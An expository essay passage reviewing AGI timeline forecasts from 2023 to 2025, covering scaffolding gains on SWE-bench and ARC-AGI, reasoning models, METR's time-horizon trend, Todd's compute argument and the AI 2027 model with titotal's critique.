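Daniel Miessler, a writer on technology and security, turned a similar idea into a dated forecast on 31 August 2023. *Why and How I Believe We'll Attain AGI by 2025-2028* (Miessler, 2023) gives no probabilities and describes the forecast as "just an intuition". He thought the human mind was a patchwork of separate parts that happen to communicate well, and that AI companies, with tens of billions of dollars to spend on trying combinations, would find a patchwork of their own. He listed six things he expected them to vary. Most, such as network size and the amount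 of data, are part of training models, and only one is about several models interacting.

On 9 November, *Why We'll Have AGI by 2025-2028* (Miessler, 2023) gave AGI a 60% chance in 2025 and a 90% chance in 2028. Its definition of AGI was less demanding than the one Miessler had used in August, which required AGI to handle any intellectual task at least as well as an average professional in the field. He now defined it as an AI system that could replace a knowledge worker on the average American salary for such work, which he put at $87,342.

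Miessler's forecast rests on combining components. He argued that sceptics were waiting for a single model to be good enough, even though ant colonies and companies achieve far more than any of their members. His example was a customer-service system with one agent at the top, others in charge of departments, and teams below them trained for particular regions, languages and kinds of question. In his view, the whole system would be an AGI even though no single agent in it was one.

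The company analogy leaves out that employees are already general. A clerk who gets a strange request can work out what to do or ask somebody sensible, and companies rely on this constantly. A manager agent with the same weaknesses as its staff might pass their mistakes upward. The salary test is also flawed, because two jobs with the same pay can differ enormously in how easy they are to automate. Miessler also allowed a separate system for each profession, so a customer service system wouldn't need accounting knowledge. Such a collection could be very valuable, but it would fail Metaculus' requirement that a system be unified, and many people would not call it general.

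It is hard to argue that such a system existed by the end of 2025, because even GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was well short of replacing remote workers. A 60% forecast implies a 40% chance of being wrong, so one miss doesn't discredit it. If "in 2025" and "in 2028" mean by the end of those years, and the system had not arrived by the end of 2025, the forecast implies a (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 75% chance that it arrives between 2026 and 2028. Miessler gave no calculation for either percentage, so the 75% is only as reliable as his intuition.

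### Kokotajlo and the planning fallacy

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI and later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had thought much harder about his dates. In late 2023, Habryka hosted *AI Timelines*, a written debate between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI about when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

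In the comments, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman made the most direct attack on the four-year figure. His test was a software project that would take a reasonably skilled engineer a week. He argued that such a project requires long-term memory and an exploratory way of working, in which one tries something, learns from it and revises the plan, and that language models lacked both. People had workarounds for both, including AutoGPT, but Newman thought they were rigid, old-fashioned programming that tends to break down in messy situations. He added that if the models needed only tedious engineering to do such work, somebody should already have shown one completing a substantial project under favorable laboratory conditions.

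Kokotajlo agreed that there would be no AGI without progress on memory and exploratory work. He expected that progress within one to three years, and thought the workarounds might be good enough after some tinkering. But he did not think the systems of 2023 could replace 99% of remote jobs, "even with a century of schlep" (tedious engineering work). He claimed only that they could be producing at least ten times as much economic value. He compared them to the internet in 2000, when many later successes were already technically possible but nobody had built them yet. Newman accepted this part.

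He then raised Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. It describes the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own plans will take. Kokotajlo replied that his forecast was a mixture of scenarios. In the shortest ones, the reasoning was "we basically already have the ingredients, we just need to assemble them", and he agreed that the planning fallacy applied to these in full. Scenarios of five years or more didn't depend on a plan. For those, he extended the trends on graphs of AI performance and asked what the resulting systems could do. He said he had already allowed for delay, and that his median would otherwise have been earlier than 2027. He thought the right correction to a plan was to double or triple its length. If somebody wanted to multiply it by ten, he would drop the plan and go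 by the graphs.

Kokotajlo's denial about the systems of 2023 rules out the strong reading of the assembly claim, even though his line about ingredients suggests it out of context. His ingredients were methods for making models as well as the models themselves. He illustrated this kind of assembly in the debate with a short scenario in which a company releases a bigger model than GPT-4 in early 2024. The model already works better than GPT-4 in an AutoGPT-style loop, and later that year the company trains it on a great deal of data to be an agent. Erdil had said that models might lose track of their reasoning over long chains of thought, and Kokotajlo's explanation was that nobody had trained them to have trains of thought.

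Newman's best reply about those methods was that language models had improved so fast partly because the internet supplies a huge amount of text to learn from. There is no comparable supply of records of somebody thinking through a problem for a week or tracking down a complicated bug. He thought companies would eventually succeed, but they would need new techniques, and four years was too short to invent, scale up and sell them. He was much less confident about 2030. Kokotajlo had said in the debate that a huge amount of training on short tasks and a small amount on long ones would probably be enough. Training runs could test this disagreement.

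Newman was right to concede the point about trends. The slope of a graph already includes past delays and failed plans, so it makes no sense to halve it in case of more. But a trend gives a date for AGI only after someone has decided which level on the graph counts as AGI, and that decision can be too optimistic, just as a plan can. Kokotajlo came close to admitting this when he said he was trying to picture what very high scores would mean for "fuzzier stuff that isn't being measured yet". He also admitted in the debate that he had fallen for the planning fallacy before, by assuming that at least one company would enthusiastically take the fastest route to AGI. He thought this mistake had made his forecasts a few years too early.

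Later comments on *AI Timelines* partly support each side. Kokotajlo wrote that events had reached roughly the fourth stage of his sketch, a few months behind its schedule. In the fifth stage, an AI does nearly all the research at the company that made it. He had offered the sketch as a thought experiment that ran about a year faster than his median forecast, so a delay of a few months supports that forecast. Cotra reported that agents had improved on tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected, and she shortened her own forecast substantially. But she had also expected to be using an agent to book flights and restaurants by then, and she still found agents useless for her own purposes. She felt closer to Newman's view on whether the benchmark gains would carry over into real work.

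## 2024: how much the code around a model adds

Kokotajlo and Newman disagreed partly about how much tinkering with the code around a model could achieve. One can measure this by keeping the model fixed, changing the code and comparing the scores. Computing power matters too, because code that calls the model 100 times for each question uses far more of it, and some of the improvement may come from that.

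Scores on different tests are hard to compare. One scaffold might add 10 points in mathematics and a second might add 5 in programming, but the 5 points might be much harder to get. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power (compute) used for training to get the same improvement without the extra code.

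### Compute-equivalent gain

The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a plain model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a plain model would need to reach the new score.
4. Divide one by the other: CEG = C′ / C.

Davidson and colleagues give the example of LATS, a scaffold that has a model explore many possible solutions. The model writes some code, LATS runs it, and the model reflects on what went wrong. LATS then estimates which attempts are most promising and continues from those. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS did better than GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took 10 times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5. The gain from LATS is therefore above 10, because a plain model would need more than 10 times GPT-3.5's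 training compute to match GPT-3.5 in LATS.

LATS needed no further training, but it used about 80 times as much compute on each problem. If a call to GPT-4 cost 10 times as much as a call to GPT-3.5 (an invented figure), running LATS on GPT-3.5 would cost 8 times as much as asking GPT-4 directly. A scaffold like this can provide an ability before the next model exists, but it is expensive to run.

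Most of the methods in the survey had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. The gain depends heavily on the test. Toolformer, a small model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 in mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. In translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement, even though one of its tools was a translator. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate because they worked from other people's published results.

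The survey lists how much further training each method needs, which helps to separate the strong reading of the assembly claim from the middle one. Several methods need none, including showing the model a few solved examples, asking it to reason step by step, and running it in LATS. Each of these had a gain of roughly 10 or more on at least one test. Most of the others need some training, typically less than 1% of the original compute. Models therefore had a good deal of unused ability even when frozen, and developers could get more out of them with a little extra training.

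But a gain of 10 on one test is much less useful than 10 times the training compute, which would probably make a model better at most things. The unit also can't measure an ability that the plain model lacks entirely. For example, a plain language model can't play Minecraft, so it has no score to compare with that of Voyager, an agent that can. Voyager writes code for an action, saves it in a library and later combines the saved actions into more complex ones, so it can build up skills even though its model is frozen. Other agents in the survey could search a file system for a password but failed to create a Bitcoin wallet, which suggests that the new abilities were still narrow.

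### GPT-4 in different scaffolds on SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests whether an AI can fix real faults in software. The system gets a program's code and a user's description of a problem, and it has to edit the code. Hidden tests then check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of these tasks, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. The weakest scaffold looked up passages of code related to the problem, pasted them into the prompt and had GPT-4 write a fix. The strongest, CodeR, assigned several copies of the model different jobs, such as reproducing the fault, finding the code responsible, editing it and testing the result.

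The difference was tenfold partly because the starting point was very low. A programmer who couldn't run any code or look at another file would also do badly. Much of the gain probably came from letting GPT-4 do both, as programmers normally can.

OpenAI found that Agentless was the best open-source scaffold for its newer model, GPT-4o. Agentless follows a fixed procedure instead of letting the model decide what to do next. The model narrows down the location of the fault and writes several possible fixes, and the code then uses tests and a vote to choose one. This works well for repairing software, but somebody had to design it for that one kind of job, as with the scripts in Socratic Models. A high score from such a scaffold is therefore weaker evidence for a general prototype than the same score from a general loop.

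Changing the test can affect a model's score as much as changing the code around the model. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench tasks and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software developers had checked for OpenAI. In one of the original tasks, a hidden test required a warning with exact wording that the problem description didn't mention. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks the developers checked, though it admitted that some of those were probably good.

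SWE-bench also runs different language models in the same minimal loop, with no special tools, to compare them fairly. In July 2025, its developers announced that a 100-line Python scaffold had scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified, about twice GPT-4o's score with the best open-source scaffold a year earlier. Better models had made most of the elaborate code unnecessary for this level of performance. Epoch AI nevertheless considers the scaffold as important to the score as the model's raw capabilities. Both can be true, because a good scaffold can help every model while the models themselves improve quickly.

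Some of the improvement on this test may not be real. According to Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in 2026 partly because 59.4% of the problems it audited had faulty tests. The audit concentrated on problems that models often failed, so the share across the whole benchmark is probably lower. The other reason was that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes word for word, so they had evidently seen them in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Memorised answers are a bigger problem for comparisons between old and new models than for the GPT-4 result, where both scaffolds used the same model.

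### Greenblatt's thousands of programs

The first ARC-AGI test consists of puzzles with coloured grids. A puzzle usually gives three examples of a grid before and after some transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet designed the test so that memorised knowledge would be of little use.

In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent about six days building a scaffold for it. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, describes the procedure:

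1. GPT-4o receives the puzzle as images and text, together with handwritten examples of careful reasoning.
2. It writes about 5,000 Python programs, each an attempt at the rule.
3. The code runs the programs on the puzzle's examples and picks the 12 most promising failures.
4. GPT-4o sees what those 12 produced and writes about 3,000 corrected versions.
5. The programs that get all the examples right vote on the answer, and the code submits the three most popular answers.

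If each program has a 0.05% chance of being right, 5,000 independent attempts will include at least one right program with probability 1 − 0.9995⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 92%. The extra attempts help only because the examples show which program to keep, and they don't help if the model has no chance of writing the right program.

Greenblatt got 50% on a sample of 100 public puzzles. He had scored 25% with an early version of the prompt and 1,024 programs per puzzle. Better prompts and more programs raised this to 37%, and the correction step added the remaining 13 points. He estimated that without corrections, even his best prompt would need 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50%. Each doubling of the number of programs added only about 3 points.

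The project cost around $40,000 in GPT-4o fees, including a lot of inefficient experimenting. ARC Prize then tested a version that wrote 2,048 programs per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that this version scored 42% on the public puzzles and 43% on an unpublished set, while GPT-4o with a simple prompt scored 9% and 5%. The similar scores on the two sets make it unlikely that GPT-4o had simply memorised the public answers.

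An improvement from 5% to 43% with a frozen model is strong evidence that results from a plain prompt can badly understate what a model can contribute to a system. It is much weaker evidence for a prototype AGI. Greenblatt wrote the prompts and gave GPT-4o text versions of the grids because it processed images poorly, and none of this would help with planning a conference, for example. Most jobs also don't come with three solved examples that a program can use to check every attempt. One commenter objected that a human had devised the method and only handed some of the work to GPT-4o. Greenblatt replied that giving someone examples and many attempts isn't doing their thinking for them, but he agreed that solving ARC-AGI this way wouldn't indicate general intelligence.

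### Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling"

In the same month, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length case for AGI by 2027. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, takes Aschenbrenner's "AGI" to mean technology that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people.

Aschenbrenner started from the four years of improvement between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which he compared to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement of a talk he gave, lists the trends behind that improvement. Training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of roughly 3.2, and more efficient algorithms contributed about the same again. Together they make a factor of 10 a year, or 10,000 over four years. *Summary of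 Situational Awareness* gives the range as 3 to 6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand to a million. Four years after GPT-4's release in March 2023 is 2027, and he thought a second improvement of the same size could produce an expert.

A model that can only answer questions in a chat window can't replace an employee, even if it has expert knowledge. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner argued that existing models were "hobbled" in obvious ways that developers would fix. Longer context windows would let a model take in everything a new employee learns about a job, extra computing time would let it reason slowly and carefully, and full access to a computer would let it act. He concluded that these changes should turn chatbots into something like "drop-in remote worker replacements".

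This argument doesn't depend on the strong reading of the assembly claim. Its forecast includes much better models as well as better code, and some of the fixes involve further training.

Aschenbrenner had a measured trend for the growth in compute and efficiency, but none for unhobbling, which his main graph left out. The compute-equivalent gain offers a rough conversion, in which a gain of 10 is worth one order of magnitude, or about a year of his trend. But it applies to one test at a time, and Davidson and colleagues couldn't determine how much several enhancements would achieve together, so nobody could add up the published gains to calculate when a chatbot would become a remote worker.

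Some readers also doubted that the fixes were as easy as Aschenbrenner suggested. One pointed out that context windows had already grown surprisingly large but had helped less than expected, and that the gap between a chatbot and an agent still seemed "stubbornly large". Aschenbrenner was right about slow reasoning, which OpenAI built into a model within months.

### The debate over general reasoning

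Scaffolds and bigger models might both disappoint if language models can't reason about unfamiliar problems. The LessWrong writer eggsyntax raised this possibility in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, which reviewed research showing that language models often failed at planning, scheduling and new visual puzzles. The follow-up series, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, argued that AGI would need at least one more major breakthrough if this limitation is real and neither larger models nor scaffolding can overcome it.

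Chollet thought the limitation was real. He had said that language models were "basically frozen at inference time", when people are using them, and weren't learning anything or putting together new programs for the task in front of them. He pointed out that children could solve ARC puzzles, while models with vastly more knowledge could not.

Greenblatt thought his result contradicted this. He argued that scoring 50% requires at least a little learning on each puzzle, and that picking the best of a few thousand programs isn't enough to count as learning by itself, because thousands of random programs would almost never include the right one. GPT-4o must therefore have learned something from the examples in its context window, although far less than a person would.

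Chollet answered that generating programs and running them to see which ones work is program synthesis, an approach he had long recommended. There are far too many possible programs to search blindly, so a language model is useful for suggesting where to look. In his view, Greenblatt's system combined a language model with a search and provided little evidence about language models alone.

GPT-4o's 5% with a simple prompt fits Chollet's view of language models, but Greenblatt's argument makes it hard to maintain that they learn nothing from their context. The claim that a prototype could be assembled from existing models hardly depends on which component is responsible for solving new problems. If a language model can't solve them alone but can with a search, a builder can include the search. Chollet's position is therefore a serious objection to a bare model becoming AGI but a much weaker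 one to an assembled system, provided that somebody can find a good way to check answers outside puzzles and programming.

The main reason eggsyntax gave for doubting scaffolds was that many people had spent a year trying to build useful agents, with no obvious obstacle, and the agents still didn't work well. Seth Herd accepted that this was evidence against his view and that the job was harder than he had expected. But he thought people had mostly tried the simplest ideas, and that research on human thinking suggested many other ways around the models' weaknesses, several of which could work fairly quickly.

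Having several routes helps only if they can fail separately. Suppose there are four, each with a 20% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. But if all four depend on the model noticing its own mistakes, and it can't, they all fail. Herd himself cited research which found that the models of 2023 could not reliably correct their own reasoning. He also declined to describe most of his routes in public, because he worried about speeding up dangerous work. This was understandable, but it left others unable to judge whether the routes were independent or whether 20% was reasonable.

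He suggested GPT-5 as a test. Scaffolds should work much better with it if GPT-4 was just short of what they need, and should keep failing otherwise. Agents became much better with later models, but developers had also trained those models to reason and use tools, so the improvement doesn't show that a slightly larger GPT-4 would have been enough.

Another commenter suspected that people would call whatever eventually worked "scaffolding". To prevent this, eggsyntax said that a breakthrough in the model itself wouldn't count. This distinction became important three months later, when OpenAI released a new model.

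### Step-by-step reasoning moves into training

In 2022, researchers found that language models solve more problems if the prompt includes examples of step-by-step reasoning. The model then writes out its own intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and can use each one to work out the next. Prompting a model this way doesn't change its weights, so it belongs to the strong reading of the assembly claim. Other researchers soon trained a model on chains of thought it had written itself.

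OpenAI did this on a large scale with o1, which it released in preview in September 2024. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the model writes large numbers of chains of thought, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes the successful kinds more likely. OpenAI published few details, but ARC Prize guessed that the rewards came from automatic checks in mathematics and programming and from human ratings elsewhere. After this training, the model reasons at length without being asked.

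ARC Prize gave o1-preview the same simple prompt as GPT-4o. It then tested an early version of o3, the next model in the series, in December. These are the scores on the unpublished puzzles:

| System | Score | Main difference from GPT-4o with a simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 5% | None |
| o1-preview, simple prompt | 18% | Training to reason |
| GPT-4o in Greenblatt's scaffold | 43% | Code and prompts only |
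| o3, 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% | More advanced reasoning, with training on ARC puzzles |
| o3, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% | The same, with far more computing |

Greenblatt's scaffold still beat o1-preview comfortably, so the first reasoning model had not removed the need for good code. The extra reasoning also made o1-preview slow. It took 70 hours on the 400 public puzzles, compared with 30 minutes for GPT-4o. By December, o3 had overtaken the scaffold, though the comparison is not entirely fair because OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) puts the cost per puzzle at $26 with 6 attempts and $4,560 with 1,024, while a person would solve one for about $5.

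Both sceptics partly changed their minds. Chollet wrote that the o series had fixed the older models' inability to combine what they knew in new ways. He suspected that o3 was searching through possible chains of thought, much as Greenblatt's code had searched through possible programs. The important difference was that a computer can run a Python program to see whether it works, but another model has to judge a chain of thought written in ordinary language, and it may judge badly when the problem is unfamiliar. Chollet still didn't consider o3 an AGI, because it failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to do poorly on the harder ARC-AGI-2. After o1-preview did much better on planning puzzles, eggsyntax became significantly more inclined to think that language models could reason generally.

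This mostly counted against the strong reading. Greenblatt had shown that code could get far more out of a frozen model, but OpenAI then got better results by changing the model. Training a model to reason also leaves less for a prompt to add. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues had already found that step-by-step prompting produced smaller gains in more recent models. If someone now builds a prototype with a simple loop around a reasoning model, it won't show that GPT-4 needed only the right code, because the later model already does part of what that code was supposed to do.

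The middle reading gained the most support, since o1 showed that training a model to use a technique can work better than asking it to. That reading also became harder to distinguish from the weakest one. When further training used less than 1% of the original compute, one could reasonably call the result the same model with some adjustments. OpenAI did not publish the corresponding figure for o1 or o3, and if the extra training was large enough, it makes more sense to call them new models. People who expected later models to be necessary could therefore cite the same results as evidence.

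Herd had worried about this outcome before o1 appeared. He hoped that agents would reason in separate steps that people could read, and he feared that companies would train planning and reasoning into the models, which he thought would remove many of the safety advantages. But training can't take over everything a scaffold does. Training can teach a model to keep good notes, but a frozen model still needs another part of the system to store new facts, such as which swimming class was full this morning.

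## 2025: how forecasters arrived at dates near 2028

Aschenbrenner had no measured trend for how quickly chatbots were turning into workers. In March 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, published one. METR tested complete agents, so its measure combines improvements in training and in code. Several of that year's best-known forecasts relied on this trend.

### Measuring agents by the length of their tasks

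The number is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, worked it out in five steps:

1. They put together 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the easiest was to pick out the shell script from four file names. One of the hardest was to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes a person about eight hours.
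2. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, for 2,529 hours in total. The average time of those who succeeded became the length of the task.
3. Each agent tried each task about eight times, and an automatic check marked every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. For each agent, the researchers fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's horizon.
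5. They plotted the horizons against the models' release dates, on a logarithmic scale, and drew a straight line through them. The slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in step 4 has the form

```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^β)
```

where β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When the length equals the horizon, the fraction is 1, and the chance is 50% whatever β is. Take an agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86 (an invented figure, though a realistic one). It would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 64% of half-hour tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Real agents don't follow the curve exactly. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the best models of the time almost always succeeded on tasks under 4 minutes and succeeded less than 10% of the time beyond about 4 hours.

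GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, and OpenAI's o3 soon reached 110 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled every 207 days.

Kwa and colleagues also read some of the failed attempts. In 12 of 31 failures, a GPT-4 agent kept repeating an action that didn't work, which AutoGPT's users had complained about in 2023. An o1 agent did this in only 2 of 32 failures, although it gave up too early in 16. Herd had suggested fixing the repetition with an extra call to the model, but the problem largely went away with better models. This fits the weaker readings of the assembly claim.

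### From one hour to one month

METR extended the line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. New employees often start to be useful after about a month, so an agent that could work for that long might also be able to learn its way into a job. Starting from one hour in February 2025, the calculation is short:

```
doublings needed     = log2(167)  ≈ 7.4
at 7 months each     ≈ 52 months  → mid-2029
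at 4 months each     ≈ 30 months  → August 2027
```

The forecast date depends most on whether the doubling time is seven months or four. Seven months is the average since 2019, while four is close to the pace after the start of 2024, which Kwa and colleagues put at 143 days (4.7 months) for the 2024 models alone. They had little confidence in the faster trend because it rested on only seven models. An error in the starting point has a fairly small effect. If every horizon were ten times too long, the date would be 3.3 doublings later, or about two years at the slower pace.

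Both dates are for an agent that fails half the time. The horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter. If they are five times shorter, reaching the same task length takes 2.3 more doublings, which moves the dates to October 2030 and May 2028.

Even an agent that met the 80% standard would not necessarily be an AGI. The tasks come from software and research, and Kwa and colleagues say they are forecasting month-long software tasks, not a "1-month AGI", which would outdo most knowledgeable people at anything they could do in a month. Horizons can differ greatly between fields. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for an AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI still fails at some simple spatial reasoning problems that take people moments, while some jobs that would take people an extremely long time are quick for a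 machine.

The tasks were also tidier than most work. They had automatic scoring, and few of them involved other people or a changing situation. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at about the same rate. If that also holds for work much messier than anything in the test, the trend still leads to AGI, but later than the software date.

How much work gets done in a month also depends on who does it. METR's professionals were skilled but new to each task. When METR tried agents on small fixes to its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times. At those ratios, an insider could do a month of a newcomer's work in 9 to 33 hours. The ratio probably shrinks on longer jobs, since learning the code takes up less of the time. If it didn't, then at the slower pace, an agent that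 could do a month of an insider's work would arrive 16 to 29 months after one that could do a month of a newcomer's.

### Todd's case for 2028 to 2032

Benjamin Todd, who had been writing about AGI since 2014, set out a broader argument in the same month. He asked what was causing the progress and how long each cause could last, because he didn't want to rely on one graph. He named four causes: larger base models, training in reasoning, longer thinking time, and agent scaffolds.

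His calculation for the first was much like Aschenbrenner's. Compute and efficiency together were growing about twelvefold a year, so another increase as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would take until around 2028. The largest training run would then cost about $10 billion, which Google, Microsoft or Meta could afford.

Training to reason had far more room to grow. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just reproduced many of o1's results, and Todd thought this stage of its training had probably used only about $1 million of computing. The leading companies could spend a thousand times as much. They also didn't need to find new text, because they could train each model on correct solutions that the previous one had written. As for thinking time, he estimated that GPT-4o could usefully do about as much reasoning as a person does in a minute, and o1 about as much as a person does in an hour.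 He expected this to reach a month's worth.

The fourth cause was scaffolds that let models act as agents, and Todd called it the most uncertain. He described the same loop of model, memory and tools that builders had used in 2023, but he expected it to work because the models would be better and developers would train them on tasks the models had completed as agents. Like Aschenbrenner, he therefore predicted that a prototype would come from future models. He extended METR's trend to the end of 2028 and projected that AI would be able to do tasks that take people several weeks.

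Todd also concluded that this pace couldn't last much beyond 2030. AI chips were on course to use more than 4% of US electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase would take 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the leading AI chips, could comfortably make five times as many, but making fifty times as many would be very hard. The supply of researchers is also limited. OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and no company can repeat that many times. He expected growth to slow between 2028 and 2032 unless AI by then brought in enough money to fund its own development or could do much of the research.

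He calculated that if compute and efficiency grew by 50% a year instead of threefold, an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take more than 14 years instead of 2.5. The 14-year figure is right only if 50% is the combined growth of the two. If each grew by 50%, the improvement would take about 7 years.

The argument leads to an unusual forecast, in which AGI has a high chance of arriving in the years around 2030 and a lower chance in each year afterwards. Todd thought that AI with transformative effects by around 2030 and a slowdown were about equally likely, though his estimate moved between 30% and 80% from day to day. He was mainly forecasting AI that could contribute to AI research, and thought AI that could do almost all remote work more cheaply than people might well take longer.

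Todd also gave what he considered the best argument against his view. Reasoning training needs answers that a computer can check, while many jobs consist of deciding what to do, working with colleagues and knowing the situation well. AI might become superhuman at well-defined tasks and still be poor at these. If coding is half of an engineer's job and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer's output less than doubles. Todd responded by citing METR's trend, since longer tasks need more context and planning. The trend is some evidence, but METR's long tasks were also well defined and automatically scored, so it doesn't show whether AI will learn to do work that lacks these features.

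### AI 2027 and the speed-up from automated coding

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turned similar expectations into a story. Co-author Eli Lifland says in a podcast interview that they had found no good scenario that followed events all the way through (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). Theirs starts in mid-2025 with unreliable agents that order burritos and fill in spreadsheets, while more specialised agents begin to change programming. A fictional company, OpenBrain, then builds enormous data centres, and by the end of 2027 its AI is superintelligent.

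AI research links those two stages. The first milestone is a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The company puts copies of it to work on its own experiments. These help to produce a better AI, which takes over more of the research, and so on. Some of this speedup would come before the milestone, because weaker coding assistants already save researchers time. The forecasting model therefore took a date from the trend and moved it earlier to allow for these "intermediate speedups".

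Suppose a company is 24 months from its goal at its present speed, and after 12 months its AI doubles the speed of research (the numbers in both examples here are invented). The remaining work then takes 6 months instead of 12, for a total of 18. But automated coding may not double the speed. If writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project and the AI does it instantly, the project becomes only 1.7 times as fast, because somebody still has to choose the experiments and wait for the chips to run them. AI 2027's fast timetable depends on AI also choosing the experiments, and on the time spent running them not slowing research much.

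The title of AI 2027 is misleading about the forecast. In April 2025, each author thought the most likely year for a superhuman coder was about 2027, but Kokotajlo's median was early 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2030. Each gave at least a 20% chance that one would arrive by 2027. The team explained that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started. He then moved it to a later date, but rewriting the story would have taken a lot of work, and they thought a most likely year was about as good a choice as a median. In November they added a note to the front page to prevent misunderstandings.

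### titotal's criticism and the authors' reply

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), published in June by a physicist writing under a pseudonym, was the most detailed criticism of the timeline model. It concentrated on the shape of the curve. The model started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. The model gave about 40% weight each to exponential growth and to a "superexponential" version, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

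That small change has large effects. The forecasters disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need, and Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months while Lifland chose 10 years. These are the waiting times that the two curves imply, before any intermediate speedups:

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
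| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's far stricter requirement adds more than two years if doubling times are constant, but eight months on the second curve. Any requirement would be met within 45 months on that curve, because the shrinking doubling times add up to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite. titotal reports that when a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

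titotal argued that a curve this influential needed strong evidence, and found very little. The authors had picked the 10% without much explanation and, in the first version, allowed for no uncertainty in it. One of their arguments was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. The authors also thought that going from a week's work to a year's takes fewer new skills than going from an hour's to a week's. titotal doubted this for language models in particular, because they learn from examples, and the internet has many more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones.

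AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes in its model. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing a bug titotal had found moved the median by about 9 months. All the corrections together, including those from another critic, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder under this method from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The group considered this normal for a new field and thought that a flawed model was still better than intuition alone.

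They defended the curve itself and said they should have given the superexponential version even more weight. METR defines a task's length by how long people take to complete it. An AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, but a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. The doublings would therefore have to speed up at some point for such an AI to exist.

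The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show when the speed-up starts. Growth could stay exponential until horizons reach several months, in which case the model would give much later dates. The authors also argued that skills carry over between long tasks, so an agent able to manage a 1,000-year project could probably manage a 2,000-year one. This is convincing for very long tasks but much less so for the difference between 15 minutes and an hour, where their curve was already speeding up.

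It isn't clear how much the forecast depended on the model. Kokotajlo recalled that the team first placed AGI in 2027 because of his own median estimate, which came from arguments about training agents and a very rough version of one of the later calculations. A bug in the finished model therefore doesn't refute the forecast, but the model was never independent confirmation of it either.

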